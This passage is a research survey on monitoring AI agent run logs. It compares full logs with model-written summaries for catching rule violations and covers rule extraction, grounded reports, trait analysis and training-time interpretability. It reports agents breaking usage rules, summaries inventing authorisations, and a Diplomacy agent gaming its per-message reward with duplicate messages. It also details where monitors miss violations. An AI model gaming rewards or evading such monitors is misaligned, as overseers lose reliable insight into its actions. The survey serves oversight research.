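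The measure of success is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen run that broke the rule gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen run that kept it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two runs that broke a rule score 9 and 4, and three that kept it score 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each run that broke the rule with each that kept it gives six pairs. Five are in the right order and one is a tie, so the AUC is 5.5 / 6 = 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does giving every run the same score.

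The table shows the average AUC for each set of rules. It covers the two records and a list of each tool call with its addresses, amounts, dates and file names, which a program extracted using fixed patterns. A 31-billion-parameter version of the model read the logs for the second column of figures, and the 12-billion-parameter model read everything else.

| Rules | Full log, 12 billion | Full log, 31 billion | Extracted list | Structured record | Narrative record |
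|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, atomic | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.802 | 0.865 | 0.882 |
| SHADE-Arena, paraphrased | 0.836 | 0.898 | 0.800 | 0.862 | 0.891 |
| SHADE-Arena, compositional | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.624 | 0.705 | 0.777 |
| τ-bench, atomic | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| τ-bench, paraphrased | 0.769 | 0.829 | 0.932 | 0.910 | 0.920 |
| τ-bench, compositional | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.496 | 0.846 | 0.825 |
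| τ²-bench, atomic | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.967 | 0.979 |
| τ²-bench, paraphrased | 0.816 | 0.969 | 0.980 | 0.917 | 0.966 |

The small model did at least as well with the narrative record as with the full log on all eight sets, and significantly better on four. On SHADE-Arena's compositional rules, the small model with the narrative record also beat the larger model with full logs, by 0.777 to 0.713. Most of that lead comes from one of the four rules, which forbids emailing anyone whose address does not appear in the user's messages. The scores were 0.840 and 0.630 on that rule, and averaged 0.757 and 0.741 over the other three.

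One of those three, a limit of $100 on total payments, hardly tests whether a reader can combine facts. Of the 31 runs with a payment tool, 28 broke the limit, so a reader could do well just by noticing that the agent had made payments.

Ninety-three runs broke the email rule. The reader of the narrative record missed 20 of them, and the larger model with the full log missed 69. The small model with the full log missed only 6, but it also wrongly flagged 198 of the 207 runs that kept the rule. When Nagarajan and colleagues set thresholds to hold false alarms to about 10% or less, the reader of the narrative record caught 60% of the violations of compositional rules. With the full log, the larger model caught 45% and the small model caught 6%.

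### Why a shorter text can work better

Apart from errors, the record contains only information already in the log, so its advantage must come from how the reader uses the text. When the small model had to list the relevant actions before judging a full log, its score on SHADE-Arena's compositional rules rose to 0.772, compared with 0.780 for the narrative record on the same checks. Writing the record does this listing in advance. Length and position both seem to matter, since adding a log of all actions after the narrative record lowered the score from 0.777 to 0.691, while adding it before the record lowered the score to 0.740.

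Using a narrative record also saves tokens when a log is checked more than once. One check of a SHADE-Arena log takes about 30,100 tokens. Writing a record takes about 31,900, and each check of it about 2,100, so the record uses fewer tokens in total from the second check onwards. Eight separate checks take 48,800 tokens with a record, including writing it, instead of 240,400. The saving disappears if all the rules are available at once, because they can be checked in a single request. In a test with ten rules about calendars, checking them all against the full log in one request took about as many tokens as using a record and was about as accurate.

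The results depend heavily on which model reads the records. Qwen3.5-9B, a model from another developer, had an AUC of 0.648 on SHADE-Arena's compositional rules when it read the same narrative records. This was better than its 0.541 with full logs, but far below Gemma's 0.777.

Nagarajan and colleagues also changed rules slightly to see whether the reader noticed. In one pair, the purchase limit was one cent below the largest payment in one version and one cent above it in the other. In the 50 pairs where the two versions had opposite correct answers, the reader of the narrative record got both right 88% of the time, against 60% for the same model with the full log and 92% for the larger model. In pairs where the change should have made no difference, the reader of the narrative record got both right only 74% of the time, against 86% for the same model with the full log. Some of its apparent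 attention to the wording may therefore be instability in its answers.

### Where the full log or a script worked better

Records did worst when the evidence was in long outputs. In a separate test on 159 runs of agents that operate a computer, the narrative record scored 0.770 and the full log 0.896, with the same model reading both. Most of each log is file contents and command output, which the writer shortens. The researchers examined 20 harmful side tasks that the model caught with the full log but missed with the structured record. In eight of them, the evidence was absent from the record. In another six, the record included the evidence, sometimes word for word, but the model missed it.

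A record can also leave out who did something. In τ²-bench, both the agent and the customer can change settings, but one rule forbids the agent to turn on international roaming. In 14 runs where the agent followed this rule, the narrative record included the customer's roaming change but not who made it. The reader wrongly reported that the agent had broken the rule in 12 of them. The larger model made this mistake in none of these runs when it had the full log.

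The extracted list most closely resembles the fuzzy method's metrics, because somebody has to decide in advance what the program will extract. It scored 0.963 on τ-bench's atomic rules, which concern single actions. Comparing this score with the other readers' scores somewhat favours the list, since it had access to tool-call details that were missing from half the logs they saw. On τ-bench's compositional rules it scored 0.496, no better than guessing. Those rules require counting orders and adding up amounts, and the list leaves out the user's messages.

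A script had already worked out the right answer for every rule in the table. An organisation that still has the logs could therefore write a script for such a rule and get exact results, provided the script is correct. The first scripts for τ-bench contained errors. They matched some actions with the wrong results, and one treated JFK as an airport the user had not named, although the user had said "New York". The researchers corrected some labels and dropped two rules as ambiguous.

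A model-written record would be most valuable for checking rules that require judgement, since no script can check them. Nagarajan and colleagues tested two such rules: the agent must not send a person's private information to anyone else, and it must not make transactions or share data without a request. On these rules the narrative record scored only 0.559, compared with 0.685 for the same model reading the full log. The record was therefore close to useless in the cases where a script could least replace it. A writer told to preserve what each message said might do better, but the records would be longer.

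### What writers leave out and make up

Most omissions in the records came from condensing repeated actions. Of 611 SHADE-Arena actions with a recipient, an amount or a file, the narrative record kept that detail beside the action for 71%, and the structured record did so for 30%. In one example, the structured record condensed ten purchases into a single line and left out the amount needed to check a spending rule. The template's phrase "many purchases" would also leave out the amount, but the designer chose that omission and it happens every time.

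Invented details are harder to count. A program searched the original logs for 10,060 names, addresses, dates and amounts that appear in the narrative records, and found 82% of them. It found 99.8% of email addresses and 87.6% of amounts. The missing values may not be invented, because the program made mistakes such as reading "$850M" as $850. The researchers checked ten of them by hand and found that all ten were mistakes of this kind, but they have not checked the other 1,793.

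Agents also summarise their own history when a task exceeds the amount of text the model can handle, then continue from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined what these handoff summaries state about permission. Two AI readers confirmed that 1.2–2.4% of summaries contained a restriction the log did not support, and 0.1–1.3% contained an unsupported authorisation. They read only summaries that a set of rules had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. For an inspector, an invented authorisation is the worse error, because it makes a forbidden action look permitted.

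*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 44 failed runs to find out whether the action that caused each failure came from a summary. In one, the summary recorded "Jennifer Powell: $531.00", which differed from the transactions in the log, and the agent used the figure in its final sum without any sign of doubt. In another, the summary added a task to report a transaction, and the agent gave an answer where the benchmark expected none. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how common such errors are.

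### Taking the rules from the agent's instructions

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a program that extracts rules from an agent's own instructions. A language model reads the instructions and tool descriptions and lists every explicit, checkable rule. For an airline agent, it found 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps. Further calls to the model then compare the full log, rather than a summary, with each group of rules and give scores from 0 to 100.

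In one example, a customer suspects she has booked overlapping flights. The agent finds her seven reservations and cancels the two she names. The benchmark, τ²-bench, gives full marks because the database ends up in the right state. AgentPex gives 85, partly because the agent four times wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid. AgentPex also flags that the agent didn't check the reservations again after cancelling. That step comes from a plan that AgentPex generated for the task and the agent never saw, so missing it is weaker evidence of disobedience than breaking a written rule.

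AgentPex combines the scores into a weighted mean, capped at the lowest score on any critical check. Suppose two critical checks with weight 3 score 20 and 100, and another check with weight 2 scores 100. The mean is (60 + 300 + 200) / 8 = 70, but the final score is 20. The cap prevents high scores from hiding a critical failure, which a plain mean allowed in the game bots' rules.

Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 logs from three older models. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with full marks from the benchmark, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation of procedure. That figure sounds more alarming than it is, because the most common violation by far was writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call. The breakdown by model is more useful:

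| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with full marks from the benchmark | 41.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| Message and tool call together | 449 | 29 | 0 |
| Several tool calls in one turn | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Account changes without the required identity check | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The benchmark scores are close, but seven missing identity checks could matter far more to an airline than 449 badly timed messages, so audits should report some measure of severity along with the number of violations.

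The evidence that AgentPex detects violations correctly is thin. People checked 13 of its reported violations and agreed with all of them, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in five. They checked only two cases that it had passed, so its rate of missed violations is unknown. Rule extraction did well in similarly small checks. The instructions fully supported nine of ten extracted rules, and nine of ten passages from the instructions had a matching rule.

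Sharma and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.680 for predicting failure on the benchmark from the scores for output rules. A run can break rules and still reach the right outcome, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the scores find violations. The researchers scored each log only once, with a setting that makes the model's answers vary, and did not measure how much repeated scores would differ.

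For each log, AgentPex makes about nine model calls and uses about 78,000 tokens, at an estimated cost of $0.019. Working from a stored record would reduce the amount of text to read, but a record of actions would probably not show whether a message and a tool call were sent together.

### Tying each claim to the log

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, divide the summary into two parts. The first is a structured report that a program can check against the log, and the second is a short narrative based only on that report. The method starts by splitting the user's request into separate requirements. For each step and requirement, it then records three things:

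- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled;
- whether the agent's own notes or tool inputs support it;
- whether anything returned by a tool supports it.

Suppose a user asks which of two towns has more people, and the agent looks up only the first town before answering. It has treated the second town's population as settled with no evidence of either kind, so the report labels that requirement "ungrounded". If a tool had returned the second town's population and the agent had kept searching for it, the label would be "missed external evidence".

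A language model proposes these entries, and each must point to a specific place in the log. Ordinary code then discards pointers to events that do not exist or are of the wrong kind, and assigns the labels from a fixed table. The second item has a weakness. If the agent had made up a population figure and written it in its notes, the method would label the requirement "self grounded" and treat it as consistent behaviour. From the label, a reader can at least see that no outside source supported the figure.

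The researchers generated reports for 548 logs of agents answering questions. For 32 of these logs, a person built a reference report by hand. The score was the share of the reference's entries that a generated report reproduced without any mistakes. The method averaged 0.816, while a language model that filled in the same form in one go averaged 0.061. The gap is partly due to the strict scoring, since one wrong label or pointer makes the whole entry count as wrong. The method's score varied by agent, from 0.644 to 0.904.

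People then judged 46% of the narratives that a model had written directly from the log to be unfaithful to it, and none of the 32 from the full method. They checked the text against the log, so their ratings are better evidence than ratings of helpfulness. But nobody tested whether readers could find an agent's mistakes from the narratives.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on a language model alone to grade such texts. People gave 22% of the narratives written directly from the log a favourable overall rating, while the model gave 83% a favourable rating. When given the structured report, the model recognised 14 of the 16 narratives that people had found unfaithful, but the published percentages imply that it also rejected about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted. It would therefore be useful for choosing which narratives to recheck, but not for making the final judgement.

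Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, start from the agent's conclusions. Their tool, which is unrelated to the records of Nagarajan and colleagues, runs beside a coding agent and turns its log into a graph. A reviewer can select a claim such as "the new function works" and follow links back to the tests, the changed files and the original log entries. The parts of the graph deserve different amounts of trust:

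| Part of the graph | Example | How LEDGER makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace records | a command and its output, as logged | fixed code copies and indexes them |
| Evidence nodes | one test run; one changed file | a language model groups the records |
| Workflow nodes | "inspect", "execute", "validate", "claim" | a language model groups the evidence |
| Links | "produces", "checked by", "supports" | a language model chooses them |

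Kim and colleagues illustrate the tool with two sessions. In one, an agent analysed air-quality data. The graph linked its findings to the tables and plot behind them, and included a script that had failed and its repair. In the other, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for working with graphs. The agent looked at how the library handles missing points only after the first version of the function had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and tested that separately. The agent's final message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which run had covered which behaviour.

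These demonstrations show what a reviewer could see. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the links are wrong, whether a second pass over the same session gives the same graph, or whether the graph helps reviewers find more errors. They acknowledge that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible.

### What a quotation can and cannot prove

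Quotations and links to the log make a model-written sentence easier to check, though not as easy as a template. Suppose the summary in the invented example had to quote the log for every recipient, file and permission. The phrase "as the user had approved" would then have to include the user's words, and a program could search the log for them. The same kind of search would probably have caught the $531.00, unless that figure appeared elsewhere in the log. If the model cites entry 212 for "the agent emailed Dana the March invoice", a reader who opens the entry will also see the customer list and the second address.

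A matching quotation proves only that the words are in the log. Deciding whether they support the claim takes judgement. For example, the user may really have written "Yes, go ahead", but about a different email. Vineis and colleagues can add a check that the cited passage implies the claim, but this again relies on a language model. A reader can make the same check by opening the link, although the beer study suggests that many will accept a fluent account without opening it.

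Links help least when the summary omits something. If the summary never mentions the email, it has no link to entry 212, and nothing prompts a reader to open that entry. A fixed program could help by listing every sent email, payment, deletion and file change that the summary doesn't cite. A designer would still have to decide what to include, which is the older method's main limitation, but only for a short list of action types instead of the whole description.

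All of these checks require a log. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024). Both duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, which replaced the earlier date of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For systems in products under EU safety legislation, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026).

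## Surveys of large collections of agent run logs

An evaluator with thousands of run logs may want a summary such as "this agent usually tests before it edits". This sentence has the same form as the quantified sentences of Yager and Zadeh, and a program can compute it from logs in which testing and editing events are labelled. For text logs, labelling the events is the hard part, and a second language model often does it.

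### From public logs to traits

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, tested whether the models behind agents have stable habits. They collected 345,667 logs from 21 benchmark sources and analysed 8% of them:

| Stage | Logs left |
|---|---|
| collected | 345,667 |
| without unsuitable models, incomplete logs and very short runs | 213,796 |
| with at least ten logs per combination of model, task type and harness, and two task types per model | 179,747 |
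| with at most 30 logs sampled per combination | 27,803 |

A harness is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The cap of 30 reduces the share of the sample that comes from large sources. One question-answering benchmark supplied 65,915 logs, of which 90 remained. Official and community runs of one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, still make up 51% of the sample, although Zhao and colleagues state that no source dominates it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks fall under six of the twelve task types, so some of the agreement "across tasks" is between tasks from the same benchmark.

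A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then read the sample step by step. It copied up to three short quotations from each step and assigned each quotation to one of ten groups, such as planning, reasoning or executing. From these labels, a program computed 211 features per run, including how often each group occurs, how often one group follows another, and whether a group comes early or late. For example, if 40 steps contain planning and 30 of them are followed by a step that contains executing, the feature "planning, then executing" is 0.75, meaning "the agent usually acts right after planning". A dictionary program added 107 features by counting kinds of words, such as "we" or "never".

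To separate the model's habits from its surroundings, the researchers estimated how much each task type and harness raises or lowers a feature, and subtracted that amount. They then applied three tests:

| Question | Minimum | Features left of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Do two random halves of a model's runs on the same task type agree? | 0.7 | 179 |
| Do differences between models hold from one task type to another? | 0.3 | 118 |
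| What share of the remaining variation lies between models? | 0.10 | 79 |

Finally, factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together from model to model, reduced the 79 features to six traits:

| Trait | A model with a high score … | Example |
|---|---|---|
| planful | states its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| deliberate | analyses what it has observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code |
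| talkative | writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o |
| responsible | uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| energetic | narrates its own checking ("let me check") | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp |
| absolutist | uses many words like "not", "never" and "all" | Gemini 3 Pro |

The researchers chose these names after the calculation, and some would mislead a reader who hasn't seen the definitions. A model counts as "responsible" if it writes politely, whether or not it deletes files without permission. The words "close" and "many" have the same problem, but a reader is even less likely to guess how these names are defined.

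Newer models tend to be more planful and less "responsible". Planfulness was the only trait with a significant positive correlation with task success (0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1). Zhao and colleagues conclude that planning directly aids success, but newer models may plan more and succeed more for separate reasons. The score also counts only plans that appear in the log, so a model whose provider withholds its reasoning may look less planful than it is. The models' answers to personality questionnaires hardly matched the traits measured from their logs, so asking an agent about itself is a poor substitute for reading its logs. Self-reported extraversion, for example, had a correlation of only 0.07 with "energetic".

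A trait describes an average, and individual runs can differ greatly from it. Differences between models accounted for only 24% of the remaining variation in the share of a model's labels that were planning. The other 76% came from differences between runs of the same model.

The researchers also repeated the whole analysis twelve times, leaving out a different task type each time. The planful and deliberate traits reappeared in every rerun, but only six reruns produced exactly four traits of wording, and "absolutist" was the least stable.

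The labels are much less reliable than these reruns suggest. One person labelled 56 steps from eight logs for comparison, and agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model found planning in 22 steps and reasoning in 18, while the person found them in 11 and 8. The planful and deliberate traits depend on these two labels. None of the three tests would reveal this problem, because a labeller that makes the same mistake every time produces stable and consistent features. The wording traits avoid the problem because a program counts the words directly.

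### Proposing patterns and testing them

A fixed list of behaviours can't reveal a fault that falls outside the list. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, let language models look for any pattern, but they separate proposing a pattern from testing it. "Scout" agents read a sample, typically 50 to 200 logs, and propose hypotheses. An "Investigator" agent then takes one hypothesis and tests it on the collection:

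1. It has a smaller model answer a fixed question about each log, such as whether the code ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing.
2. It counts the answers and compares groups, for example successful and failed runs.
3. It marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, and adds the count and at least eight quotations from named logs.

Only confirmed findings are meant to enter the report. One finding, from 250 runs on very hard academic questions, is that of the 112 runs that used Python and gave a wrong answer, 94 (84%) had code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. A program can recompute the 112 from recorded results, but the 94 depends on a language model's judgement. The finding is also less surprising than it sounds, because when code runs without errors and the answer is wrong, a wrong approach is one of the few explanations left.

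When Manglik and colleagues audited the reports on two benchmarks, all 951 cited logs existed, and every figure that a program could recompute from recorded results was correct. However, only 62% of the quotations on one benchmark and 41% on the other matched the log word for word. Across all the systems compared, a language model judged about 82% of the findings to be fully supported by the logs they cited. When the researchers deleted the findings it had judged unsupported, AI judges still preferred the original version in 13 of 16 comparisons. The judges seem to reward a report for having more findings, even if some are unsupported.

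The best evidence comes from an experiment in which twelve software engineers had 90 minutes to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. Half received a report from Insights Generator. The others received one from a general coding agent that also divided the work between proposers and testers but lacked the shared data tools. The first group's agents solved 57.4% of 100 unseen tasks, and the second group's solved 43.2%. If the reports were equally useful, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 1.6% of the time. But everyone in a group read the same report, so the result is stronger evidence about these two reports than about the methods that produced them.

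The gain over the original agent is harder to judge. The original scored 27.0% in the main results, but 44% in the engineers' briefing, which used a separate set of 50 tasks. If the test tasks were as hard as those 50, the second group gained nothing. A third group without a report would have shown how much the engineers could do unaided.

On longer office tasks, the two groups' agents scored 20.5% and 18.4%, compared with 19.4% for the original. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Ratings again did not reflect the difference in performance, as twelve experts gave individual spreadsheet findings from the two systems nearly the same average, 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5.

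Testing is also the first step to be dropped when the budget is small. With a limit of $10 or $25 per report on the long office logs, the system never reached the point of running an Investigator, so its reports contained only untested proposals. Without a limit, it used about twelve Investigators and cost around $174 per report. Using a cheaper open model reduced that to $19.

### Changes during training

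Logs from successive stages of training can show how an agent's behaviour changes. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and used two methods to look for changes in its behaviour.

In the first method, a language model summarised each log and then each batch of logs. A second model read the batch summaries and proposed hypotheses, including that the agent increasingly turned against Germany.

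On the second route, the researchers fed the logs to a separate model from Google's Gemma family and recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits these numbers into about 262,000 features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic or style. A program then found the features that became more or less common during training, and a language model described them and grouped similar ones. One group captured the agent's habit of posing as Napoleon. These features describe the text the agent wrote, not its internal workings.

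Three experts marked each hypothesis as helpful or not. AI judges then guessed which of two short excerpts came from later in training, first without the hypothesis and then with it:

| Source of the hypotheses | Experts' mean rating (0 to 1) | Significantly helped the AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| language-model summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 |
| groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 |
| single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 |

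The summaries were rated highest but did worst on the second test, which favoured the features. One excerpt in each pair came from a passage that illustrated the hypothesis, so a judge who knew that talk of Napoleon increases with training only had to look for mentions of him. A change in strategy over a whole game, by contrast, rarely shows in a 250-token excerpt.

Next, 32 people tried the same task with 18 of the hypotheses. The best hypothesis, about dividing the map into spheres of influence, raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points. The one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several of the excerpts contained no foreign language. Only one hypothesis from the summaries helped. The figures for individual hypotheses are rough because each had only about 15 answers, but they support the researchers' warning that a plausible description can be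 less useful than no description.

The features revealed real faults. The agent earned a small reward for each message, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A keyword search confirmed both habits. In a second training run that failed to improve, the agent had not learned to use the tool that ends a phase of the game. One feature showed this problem three batches before the rewards did. A simple count of calls to that tool would probably have shown the same thing, if anyone had thought to include it.

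Yan and colleagues also put ten of the grouped hypotheses into the instructions of an untrained model, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report ten games per condition, but their test statistic of 2.91 matches twenty games per condition. With ten, the same averages and spreads give a statistic of 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

### Reading a state diagram

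Counts of which action follows which can also form a state diagram, a map of situations with arrows for the steps between them. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built such diagrams from twelve public collections. Their method has four steps:

1. A rule turns each message in the log into a symbol, such as the name of the tool the agent called. The collections needed between 6 and 42 symbols.
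2. Each symbol becomes a state that means "this was the last action", and the program adds a starting state.
3. The program draws an arrow wherever one action followed another, and counts how often this happened.
4. It deletes any arrow that it saw only once, unless that arrow is the only way out of its state.

An invented example with 20 runs of a coding agent looks like this:

| Last action | Next action, with counts |
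|---|---|
| start | search 20 |
| search | edit 26 |
| edit | test fails 24, test passes 18, submit 8 |
| test fails | edit 18, search 6 |
| test passes | submit 12, edit 6 |

Each row with several entries is a branch and can be written as an if-then sentence. The third row becomes "if the agent has just edited, it runs the tests (84%) or submits without testing (16%)", and the fourth becomes "if a test has just failed, the agent edits again (75%) or goes back to searching (25%)".

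Even a diagram this small needs careful wording. This agent usually tests after an edit but doesn't usually test before one, since only 24 of the 50 edits came directly after a test. Only 16% of the edits were untested, but each of those eight was the last edit before submission, so 40% of the runs ended with untested work. A report should state whether a percentage refers to steps or to runs.

Cho and colleagues checked diagrams against new runs by measuring replay fitness, the share of a run's actions that a program can follow along the arrows before it gets stuck. It was at least 0.997 on the eight main collections of real runs. This is a weaker result than high fidelity in a replay test, because replay fitness counts rare arrows the same as common ones. An agent that always submitted without testing would fit the example perfectly. However, the diagrams rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled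 action sequences.

The counts on the arrows are more informative. Across five collections, knowing the last action reduced the uncertainty about the next one from the equivalent of about 5.4 equally likely options to 1.9. Replay fitness did not help predict which runs would fail. Features computed at each state, such as error rates, message lengths and how unusual the agent's steps were, predicted failure with an AUC of up to 0.94 for telephone-company customer service. For one collection of coding runs, their AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.72 for simple statistics such as run length.

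Early warnings were less impressive. A monitor that flagged coding runs about a third of the way through had an F1 score of 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 that flagging every run would have scored, because 84% of the runs failed.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) starts with a tree of all recorded sequences and merges two points only if similar actions follow them. A first failed test and a fifth can therefore have separate states, which would be impossible if a state recorded only the last action. A language model invents the categories of action, merges near-duplicates and labels each step, so nobody has to write rules for a new task. However, another model might divide the same actions differently.

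Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' case study covers an agent that tests the security of twelve deliberately vulnerable practice computers, with 20 runs on each. They reduced one diagram from 57 states to seven by keeping only the shortest paths to success. In another reduced diagram, an important step was no longer visible because it had been merged into a group. Step-by-step hints from the diagrams raised a weaker model's successes from 1 to 23 in 60 attempts, which suggests that the diagrams captured something useful. The hint system also kept the model from repeating itself, which may account for part of the gain. The researchers plan to study whether people understand the diagrams.

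Twenty runs are too few to estimate precisely how often an agent takes a branch. If it takes the branch in 6 of 20 runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

### Patterns from the tools, the sample or chance

A pattern in agent logs may come more from the harness than from the model. Cho and colleagues made diagrams from the logs of four models on the same customer-service tasks. Diagrams built from one model's logs fitted the other models' logs at 0.96 to 0.99. A diagram combining all four models' logs fitted each model perfectly, but this is weaker evidence because the diagram included each model's own arrows, which almost guaranteed the fit. They conclude that tools, tasks and prompts shape the structure more than the model does. Models could still have stable traits, because they can follow the same arrows with different frequencies. A sentence about what "this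 agent" usually does should therefore name both the model and the harness.

Benchmark runs may also differ from ordinary use. All of Zhao and colleagues' logs come from benchmarks, where tasks have a fixed end and usually a grader, though they call the logs "real-world". They also balanced successful and failed runs where they could, so a behaviour's share of the sample doesn't show how common it is even on the benchmarks. An organisation that wants to describe its own agent needs to sample its own logs.

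Finding rare behaviour requires very large samples. Suppose each of r arrows appears in at least a share p of all runs. Cho and colleagues show that, if the runs are independent, the chance that N runs miss at least one arrow is at most r × e^(−pN). For 51 arrows that each appear in at least 1% of runs, 693 runs reduce this risk to at most 5%. If each arrow appears in only one run in 10,000, about 69,000 runs are needed. Even then, the method deletes most arrows that occur only once in the sample, so the diagram could omit a one-time action. Printing a list of the deleted arrows would keep them visible to readers.

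Testing many patterns produces false positives. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one in twenty patterns that don't exist will pass by chance. Yan and colleagues scored 262,000 features in eight ways, which makes about 2.1 million correlations. If none were real, about 105,000 would still pass. Their later tests remove many of these accidents, but they use excerpts from the same training run as the hypotheses. The Napoleon habit may therefore be a quirk of that run rather than a general effect of training.

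The simplest safeguard against chance findings is a stricter significance threshold. Zhao and colleagues compared six traits with five self-reported personality scores. Three of the 30 correlations passed the 5% threshold, but none passed after the researchers divided it by 30. Manglik and colleagues instead tell investigators that they must not generalise from comparisons of fewer than 20 logs, should repeat important comparisons on different samples, and must state how confident they are. But the logs that suggested a pattern stay in the collection used to test it, so the test is hardly independent when a Scout has read up to 200 of 250 logs.

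Picking the best of several results can overstate an improvement. In one experiment, a coding agent repeatedly revised an office agent using Insights Generator reports. The best of seven rounds solved 42 of 144 test tasks, compared with about 31 for the original agent. Choosing a version by its results on separate validation tasks would have given one that solved only 28 test tasks. Manglik and colleagues therefore describe the 42 as an upper bound.

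A stronger safeguard is to propose patterns from one part of a collection and test them on another. Cho and colleagues, for example, build a diagram from four fifths of the logs and test it by replaying the rest. If a fault occurs only three times, splitting the collection leaves too few cases to test, so somebody has to read the three runs.
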